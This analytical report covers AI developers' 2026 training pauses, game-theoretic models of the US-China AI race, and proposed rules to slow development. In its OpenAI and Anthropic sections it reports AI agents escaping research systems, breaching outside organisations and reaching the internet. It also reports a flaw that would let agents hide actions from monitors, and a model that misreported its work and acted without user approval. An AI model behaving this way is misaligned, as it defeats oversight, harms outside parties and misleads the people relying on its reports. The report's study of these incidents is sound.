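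Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay perhaps the first public example of a frontier developer slowing down a model because of cyber concerns. Still, OpenAI always said it would release Astra eventually, and Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued throughout. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the largest run had restarted on 28 August, although some small experimental runs were still on hold.

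OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it watches. Over time, monitoring could take more computing power away from research than the pause did. If the monitored activity took up half of a company's computing power, monitoring would need another 10 percent of the total. Over a year, that equals the computing power lost in a complete halt of about five weeks. A rival that didn't monitor its models could use that computing power for other work.

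OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Brockman called it a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The delay probably didn't hurt OpenAI's standing much on at least one measure. Artificial Analysis, a testing company quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 5 points higher. But the result depends on the measure used. Artificial Analysis revised its index four days later, and the new version put Astra and Fable level. Astra was also much better than Sol at cybersecurity tasks, so OpenAI may have lost some business from customers who wanted those skills.

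#### OpenAI in September

On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them. The flaws suggest that the pause was worthwhile, but also that OpenAI had been training powerful models in systems those models could have escaped.

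Nobody outside OpenAI has fully confirmed that it fixed its systems. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

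OpenAI said in its November statement that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but didn't say how large. In the same passage, it complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI did so because the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking the user, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later versions, so it probably didn't lose most of the work behind the model.

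#### Anthropic

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped from badly configured tests and breached three outside organisations. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

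The postponed pretraining run is a more interesting case because Anthropic said no incident prompted it. The run was due to start in November and will now start in January 2027 at the earliest. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the teams for RL, pretraining and running models, and is moving more than 100 others. Those people would otherwise have been making its models better or cheaper, so the company is giving up development work as well as six weeks. Amodei said the extra staff helped find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

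The 14-day waiting period gives up much less. Anthropic is trying it out on models that raise the frontier. For two weeks after such a model finishes training, the company won't use it to make later models more capable, but its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would have made them 20 percent faster, they get 14 days of work done instead of 16.8, a loss of less than three days. If it would have doubled their speed, they lose only 14 days of work.

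Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, which at the same 20 percent would delay research by 12 to 18 days. The gap between this and what Anthropic does alone is about what one would expect from a company that fears falling behind. But the wait is also meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps shape the next one, and two weeks of study could be useful even if research barely slows.

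### What rivals released in the meantime

While OpenAI delayed Astra, its rivals kept launching models. SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was also new when Astra appeared. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies, although in September Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

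The same thing happened during the 11-day pause. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which costs about 40 percent less to use than its predecessor. OpenAI itself released GPT-6 Sol and Luna that day, at half the price of the models they replaced, according to UDN's *OpenAI安全評估提前到訓練階段 AI雙雄新模型降價搶客*. On 30 September, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, but restricted access at first.

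There is no sign that rivals responded to OpenAI's pauses by holding back products, but this is a poor test of whether restraint spreads. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced the September pause until about 25 September, after Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. Google had only a few days to reconsider Argon, after months of work. And OpenAI had paused training, not sales, so a rival matching it exactly would have stopped training but kept releasing finished models, and outsiders would have seen nothing unusual.

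A better test would compare the start dates of each company's large training runs before and after a rival's pause became public, but companies rarely publish those dates. Anthropic disclosed its postponement on 30 November and planned the new start for January, which left rivals little time to respond.

Some evidence suggests that companies follow each other's safety practices. After Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators, OpenAI did the same, and in September it said that outsiders would examine its models during training instead of just before release. This fits Amodei's idea of a Race to the Top. But letting evaluators in does little to slow a company down, so the practice would probably spread even among companies that are racing. thezvi also complains that neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets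 to protect.

After OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi proposed that Anthropic show similar restraint. He thought Anthropic was clearly ahead and could hold off on releasing anything new at the Opus level or above until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own models or somebody caught up. By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed some launches and delayed the full internal use of one advanced model. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* attributes this to work on better tools for detecting misuse, further testing and stronger monitoring. Anthropic may have been reciprocating, or both companies may have independently run into the same dangers at about the same time.

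OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for more voluntary pauses and expects them to become common until developers agree on shared safety limits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI estudia frenar sus sistemas de inteligencia artificial más avanzados* (2026).

### Why they held back

Self-interest explains some of these decisions well. A model that lies about its work and takes unapproved actions is a bad product. Altman told CNBC that cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was part of the "normal course" of business. A carmaker that finds a fault in next year's model will also delay it, whether or not it cares about pedestrians' safety. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but that endangered everyone else.

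Fear of liability could explain the training pauses. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each of them might sue or complain to a regulator. OpenAI could easily pay damages on that scale, so liability is a stronger motive here than in a catastrophe, where damages could exceed what the company could pay (the judgment-proof problem).

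Companies may also have been thinking about future rules. Altman discussed slowing AI progress with White House officials in July, according to Infobae. In May, OpenAI had published a document explaining how its practices fit the new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). A company that has just stopped its own training can more credibly ask for limits on everyone. It can also cite the pause to tell legislators that voluntary restraint works.

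Investors' reactions were mixed. AI stocks fell after the executives called for pacing in September, and Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that this reaction was a strong incentive against slowing down. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay. But in the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also described replacing outside software with programs that Claude had helped to write, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Some investors may have bought Anthropic shares for that reason and paid little attention to the delay.

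Concern for the public is the hardest motive to confirm or exclude. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi, who follows the company closely, thinks it has done so on some occasions but not on others. The postponed pretraining is the strongest evidence of such concern in 2026, because there was no accident to clean up and no faulty product to withdraw. It would also be expected under the February policy, in which a lead makes a pause possible. If thezvi was right about Anthropic's edge in September, the company could slow down for a few weeks and still hope to be ahead.

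Anthropic's current delay has no fixed end. The other training pauses with known dates all lasted six weeks or less, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Anthropic has promised to extend its delay in January if its safety and security work hasn't progressed enough. Extending it after a rival has taken the lead would be much harder to explain by self-interest than anything a developer did in 2026.

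## The same conflict between governments

A government can slow down every frontier developer in its territory at once, which no developer can do. None of them would then have to fear losing ground to a domestic rival. But the United States and China would still worry about falling behind each other. Each government also acts for citizens whose interests may differ from its own. Rivalry and this difference in interests can therefore push governments, like companies, to develop AI faster than people want.

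### RAND's model of two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that are both trying to develop AGI. The three work at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. Each country chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one, which is faster because it gives less priority to reducing risk. Neither knows the other's choice, and exactly one of them will get AGI first. Four quantities determine what they should do:

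- *A* is the value of getting AGI first.
- *B* is the value of adopting AGI after the other country has developed it.
- *x* is the chance that a country on the baseline strategy still comes first if its rival accelerates. It is below one half.
- *c* is each country's loss from the dangers of haste. Both countries bear it in full if either one accelerates.

If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of coming first. This table gives one country's payoffs in an invented case where *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30 percent:

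| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| It stays at baseline alone | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 30, each country does best by matching the other, so it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

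Which of the two games the countries are playing depends on how much a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. Its chance of coming first rises from 50 to 70 percent, and coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so the gain is 16. In general, the gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and racing dominates whenever it exceeds *c*.

If *c* is larger than 16, the payoffs imply that a country should stay at the baseline only if it sees at least a 16/*c* probability that its rival will too. That threshold is 80 percent when *c* is 20, 53 percent when it is 30, and 16 percent when it is 100. It never reaches zero, so two countries that distrust each other completely will race however great the danger.

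This last result depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. Suppose instead that each country's haste causes half of *c*. Racing would then dominate if *c* were below 32, and restraint if it were above 32. Trust would make no difference. So it matters a great deal whether a country that joins a race makes a catastrophe more likely or only changes who causes it.

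### What verification changes

If *c* is 10 and the countries choose only once, inspectors can't help, because trust doesn't change the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, inspectors could change a country's choice, because a country whose confidence in its rival rose from 40 to 60 percent would switch from accelerating to the baseline.

Real countries can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also model countries that choose again in every round until AGI arrives. These countries can keep a pact to stay at the baseline by threatening to race permanently if anyone speeds up, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A country that cheats gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival notices.

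Suppose *c* is 10, AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and lesser forms of AI earn the countries nothing in the meantime. A country that accelerates and gets caught after one round gains an expected 1.6, a tenth of 16, but loses 10 in the race that follows, so it shouldn't cheat. By the same reasoning, the pact can survive even if cheating goes unnoticed for up to nine rounds. But if AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, the countries must catch cheating within one round, so an inspection system that is fast enough years before AGI could be too slow just before it arrives.

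A country also has more reason to cheat on the pact if accelerating brings it better products and weapons every year from lesser AI.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same beliefs about the danger. If Washington put *c* at 30 and Beijing put it at 10, Beijing would accelerate regardless, and Washington would follow if it knew this. Evidence that convinced Beijing of the danger might solve that problem, but inspections wouldn't.

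### Gaps in capability and information

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the model from *Racing to the Precipice* to two states and adds luck, so the state with the higher score (capability minus safety) is more likely to win but can lose. The greater the *decisiveness* of the race, the more reliably the higher score wins. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 98 percent if it is 20. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly increases a state's chance of winning.

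Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy is more dangerous than openness. As in the original model, openness leads closely matched states to drop most of their precautions, and secrecy leads weak ones to take large risks. In the paper's main example, openness is safer when decisiveness is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think that decisiveness rises as researchers become surer of what will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several rival countries were still publishing their findings on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the US government was about to spend enormous sums on a bomb. The same may be happening in frontier AI if developers can increasingly predict what more computing power will achieve. That would make it riskier for the United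 States and China to reveal exactly how capable their systems are.

Another of their examples is the race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. This fits the claim that states take risks when they think they are behind. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Fear of falling behind can't explain all of this build-up, because most of it came after the United States knew it was ahead.

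The danger in the model also grows if the losing state's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. This version may describe AI better than one in which only the winner's system is dangerous, since an AI agent can escape during training at any developer.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a state that is behind will use a technology before learning how to make it safe. In a simplified version of the choice, the state will lose the race if it waits. If it deploys an untested system now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The gamble is worthwhile if losing the race is more than 40 percent as bad as a disaster. If the state is further behind and has only a 5 percent chance of winning, losing has to be more than 80 percent as bad.

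So the trailing state is most dangerous when it is hostile and not very far behind. If it catches up, it can compete using safer systems, and the risk falls. If the two states are less hostile, or the trailing state is hopelessly behind, it doesn't gamble on less safe systems, and catching up raises the risk. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could therefore reduce the danger if they left China too far behind to compete, but could increase it if they turned China from an equal competitor into a desperate one.

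Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. If a weapon carries a 20 percent chance of disaster, both sides may refuse to use it. If researchers cut the chance to 10 percent, both might deploy it, and the risk would rise from zero. This matters less when states are already using their riskiest systems, because each improvement then makes those systems safer.

A leader can also give its rival a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and inspects them to check that they aren't building bombs. When technological leadership is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the two countries is neither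 too small nor too large.

### "If we slow down, China wins"

American officials often use China as a reason to go faster. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects several examples. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause could leave Americans enslaved to AI controlled by China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is close to RAND's condition for racing.

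The argument is most persuasive if AI can soon do most of the research that improves AI. A lead of a few months could then grow into a lasting one, with military advantages that the other side couldn't offset. If the United States slowed down alone, it would reduce the danger from its own systems, but Chinese developers might build equally dangerous ones a little later. The world would then face most of the same risk, and a one-party state would control the result. Nobody can currently verify a Chinese promise to slow down, so the United States can't safely give up its lead in exchange for one.

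China also seems close enough for this to matter. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate covers only released models, so the true gap may be larger if American companies are holding back stronger models than Chinese companies are. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

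The two governments' stated aims differ. The Action Plan seeks "global dominance" in AI. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but its more recent "AI Plus" policy focuses on getting people and businesses to use AI. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about adoption than about building frontier models. If so, China would lose less by coming second than Americans assume, and would have less reason to race. But China might also emphasise adoption in public while planning to take the lead.

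#### The case against racing

Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that neither country can win the competition for good unless it uses its lead to conquer or permanently disable the other. They also doubt that even very advanced AI could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, many of which aren't connected to any network. A country that thought its rival was about to try might attack first.

They add that knowledge of AI leaks quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, four months later. OpenAI had revealed little about its methods, but rivals knew from o1 that the approach worked. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. If American progress speeds up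 Chinese progress, then whether American companies race or slow down has less effect on the size of their lead.

Suppose American developers have a seven-month lead and halve their pace for a year. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks to one month. If half of Chinese progress comes from following American advances, Chinese developers slow to three quarters of their usual pace, and the lead shrinks to four months. On these numbers, the United States could slow down this much for a year and still be ahead, but not indefinitely.

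Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies leak more slowly than others. A few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking equipment for decades. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, products and employees who change jobs, whereas those industries depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

Their reply on self-improving AI is weaker. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity to stop a small lead from growing very large. They may be right, but if the leading companies automate AI research soon, as the employees' letter said they might, past delays between American and Chinese models may be a poor guide to future ones. Even then, the country in front would gain only if it could control the AI it had built. Arbel and Tokson write that racing to superintelligence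 before solving alignment is like running towards a brick wall.

#### Facts that would settle it

Most of this disagreement is about the quantities in RAND's model:

| Question | Favours racing | Favours pacing | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does a lead last? | Self-improving AI makes it permanent | Rivals copy each advance within months | *A* − *B* |
| Would slowing down change who leads? | Chinese developers keep their pace | They depend on American models and chips | *x* |
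| How much danger does haste add? | Extra months of safety work achieve little | They remove much of the risk | *c* |
| Would China slow down too? | It could cheat unnoticed | Inspectors would catch it | Each side's confidence |

In the invented example, a country gained 16 by accelerating alone. It would gain only 4 if coming first were worth just 20 more than coming second, or if accelerating raised its chance of coming first only from 50 to 55 percent. If both were true, it would gain 1, and even a small danger would make restraint worthwhile.

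There is good evidence that AI knowledge spreads quickly, which supports the critics of racing. The case for racing depends mostly on whether self-improvement will make leads permanent, and the evidence on that is poor. A government that can't settle the question has some reason to keep its lead, but it could do so by denying China chips instead of hurrying its own developers. That could give them time for extra safety work.

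The argument also supports less than its users often claim. It is a reason not to slow down a lot while China carries on, so it doesn't count against a rule that binds both countries, and it counts for little against rules that barely slow anyone. Early in his second term, Trump cancelled an order by President Biden that required developers to report basic safety information. Reporting test results to the government would not have made American companies lose a seven-month lead.

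### Why a government may prefer speed

About two thirds of Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. A government could have good reasons to ignore them, since officials may know more than voters do about China's progress or the benefits of AI. But officials also have reasons of their own to want fast development.

One source of conflict is that governments leave office before all the effects of their policies arrive. Suppose a faster pace of AI development brings the country benefits worth 5 units over the next two years and expected losses of 10 units spread evenly over ten years. A government with two years left will be in office for all of the benefits but only 2 units of the losses, so it will favour a policy that leaves the public 5 units worse off. A short term in office can also make a government too cautious. If the main benefits were medicines that arrived in eight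 years, and jobs disappeared immediately, it might slow AI down when it should speed it up.

Much of the growth and tax revenue from AI arrives before anyone knows whether the models were safe. Investment in data centres, for example, raises output years before then. When Anthropic's founders sold about $1.9 billion of shares in November, they could have owed up to about $450 million in federal tax, if nearly all of it was gain taxed at the top rate. If investors expected slower growth, they would pay less for AI shares, and the government would collect less tax when those shares were sold.

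Share prices matter to governments for other reasons too. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a 20% fall in its share price would cost its shareholders about $350 billion. Many voters own shares in AI companies through their pensions without having chosen to. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, with the tighter credit that would follow, could reduce global growth that year by 0.4 percentage points. A president facing an election might fear such a slowdown more than a small rise in the chance of a catastrophe.

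Military uses give officials another reason. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its fiscal year 2026 budget. Voters want to be safe from attack, so developing military AI quickly doesn't necessarily go against their interests. But they can't judge whether a secret programme takes sensible risks, and the people who run it gain budgets and influence if it grows.

#### Lobbying and elections

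AI companies and their investors also spend money to influence who governs and what the rules are. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules over differing state laws, said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards.

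These sums are large in politics but small for the AI industry. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $20 million about every two and a half hours and $125 million in well under a day. A developer facing a law that would delay its next model by a month could outspend most of the law's supporters and hardly notice the expense. Voters who want slower development have a collective-action problem, while the companies affected by a law are few enough to organise.

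Lobbyists use the China argument as well. Arbel and Tokson quote a trade group's leader who called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws important in the race against China, and advertisements made the same case. The argument could still be true, but its popularity in Washington is poor evidence for it.

Political spending does not always succeed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. AI companies also now fund campaigns on both sides, so their spending does not necessarily favor faster development.

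Chinese citizens have even less control over their government, because they can't vote it out. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may care less about the harm a disaster would do to their people, though this is an assumption rather than a finding about China. In their model, such a state takes more risks, which leads a democracy competing against it to take more risks too. The Communist Party also has a selfish reason for caution, because an AI that nobody could control would threaten its hold on power.

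### Where the two governments stand

When Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

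The warning channel needs much work before it can be useful. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. A likely example is an AI agent breaking into another country's computers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

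In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

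BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, but gave no details of what these would require. It said that the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

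None of these measures would slow development in either country. Incident reports could still help, because they would give both governments evidence of the same dangers and might bring their estimates of *c* closer together. Shared testing methods could help more, because if the two countries ever agreed to limit capability, they would need a common way to measure it before either could check whether the other was complying.

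Trump has ruled out such a limit for now. He told other leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", though he also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

Xi called at the same meeting for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. In July he had offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*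 (2026).

These proposals would suit a country in second place whether or not it worried about safety. Sharing technology would help China catch up, and cheap open models would win it customers and allies. Spreading capable models could also make a later slowdown harder, since more countries and companies would have to agree to it. An American government that took Xi at his word could test him by proposing something that would slow China as well, such as mutual inspection of large training runs.

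China's domestic rules are stricter than America's federal ones in some respects. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and training data, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. These rules give the government a good deal of control over chatbots' output. But they exempt systems that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they hardly limit how fast it can build more capable models internally.

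Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. McGuire doubted that such meetings could achieve much more than the September summit had.

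## Rules that would bind every developer

In Gan's model, the race slows under a rule that limits all developers at once. Developers could agree on such a rule themselves, or a legislature could impose one. Its effect depends on which part of the gap between companies' incentives and humanity's interests it closes, what enforcers must observe, and whether a company can obey its wording and still keep racing.

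### Pledges that wait for the others

A *conditional pledge* binds each company only once the others have signed. Crowdfunding works the same way, since backers pay only if the project reaches its target.

If both firms from the first section sign a conditional pledge to go slow, each gets 3. If only one signs, the pledge never takes effect, both go fast, and each gets 1. Signing is safe in both games because a firm that signs can't end up going slow alone, which was worth 0.

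The games differ once both firms have signed the pledge. In the assurance game, keeping the pledge is worth 3 and breaking it is worth 2, so the pledge needs no enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, breaking it is worth 4. The pledge removes the fear of being left behind but not the temptation to cheat, so inspectors would have to monitor each firm's actual speed. If they caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 2 to deter cheating.

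A pledge that needs every developer's signature is less likely to take effect when there are more developers. If five developers are each 80 percent likely to sign, and decide independently, all five will sign only 33 percent of the time. A pledge that needed only four signatures would take effect 74 percent of the time, but a fifth developer that didn't sign could race against four rivals that had promised not to.

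A company can also look responsible by signing a pledge whose condition will never be met. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* calls an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept". By Amodei's account, Anthropic's conduct has been less conditional. He wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

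### When slowing down together is illegal

Even a pledge that every developer wanted to keep might break American law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, or *per se*, including price fixing and "naked" output restrictions, in which competitors agree to produce less for no other purpose. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

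The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as an output restriction. Safety would then be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and told the engineers to take that argument to Congress.

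The legal risk of an agreement between developers depends heavily on its wording. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow capability development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second carries much less legal risk, but it leaves every developer free to race. A common test that models must pass before release falls between the two. The companies could defend it as a product standard, though less convincingly if its main effect was to delay everyone.

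Existing antitrust safe harbours don't help much. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If a venture notifies the government in advance, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. But the act mostly excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, as pacing would. Companies can, however, lobby together for a law, because the courts protect joint petitions to the government.

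Informal approval from officials would not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price lost, despite arguing that officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue them, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. In September, Amodei asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers. Congress could provide a waiver, or it could order each developer to slow down, so that there would be no agreement to challenge.

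### The White House Accord

The chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. They agreed to controls and audits in four layers, but Gan points out that the Accord sets no penalties and doesn't address speed.

The Accord regulates how carefully companies develop AI. Auditors checking compliance need to see a company's safety controls but not its research budget, so a company could pass every audit while doubling its spending on capability research.

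Gan concludes that the Accord won't slow the race. A racing developer's willingness to wait depends on the number of rivals, the size of the prize and the value of a head start, and audits change none of these. The conclusion assumes that audits never delay development. Each developer in the model chooses how much computing power to use for capability research, whatever its auditors find. If auditors could refuse to approve a training run, and companies obeyed them, the Accord would slow development to some extent.

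The audits might also help in an assurance game by reassuring companies that would be careful if they trusted each other. But the developers in Gan's model do better by racing even when they trust their rivals completely.

Amodei welcomed the Accord but thinks voluntary commitments are not enough, because a single company that abandons them can put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

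### Amodei's five rules

Anthropic's legislative proposals became stricter during 2026. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices were no longer enough. Its framework called for a risk report at least every six months, independent evaluators, civil penalties for false statements and government power to block risky models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

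In his essay of 30 November, Amodei discussed in more detail what happens inside a company before it has anything to sell. This table lists his five principles. The last column lists loopholes and is not a prediction of what any company would do.

| Rule | Part of the gap it acts on | What someone must observe | How to comply and keep racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before each frontier training run or internal deployment, and disclose serious incidents | Outsiders' ignorance of the danger | When runs start and what the company knows | Write one report for the regulator and use another for decisions |
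| Mandatory testing by agencies or licensed testers | Harm to outsiders, if a failed test can block a model | The model the company actually uses | Submit a weaker version |
| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Distrust between rivals, if they see the findings | Internal systems, logs and meetings | Withhold access to protect trade secrets |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor | The reward for a head start | Which model does which research | Call the research safety work, or improve models in small steps |
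| No training or deployment past set thresholds unless safeguards have improved to match | Speed itself | Both capabilities and safeguards | Choose evidence that makes the safeguards look adequate |

The loophole in the first row has some basis in practice. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's AI law that is separate from its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and keep a different one "for real" if it has to.

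Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

#### How much a waiting period would slow things down

A waiting period gives rivals two or three months to catch up before the first developer to finish a new model can use it to pull further ahead, so finishing first should be worth less. But this works only if every developer has to wait. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

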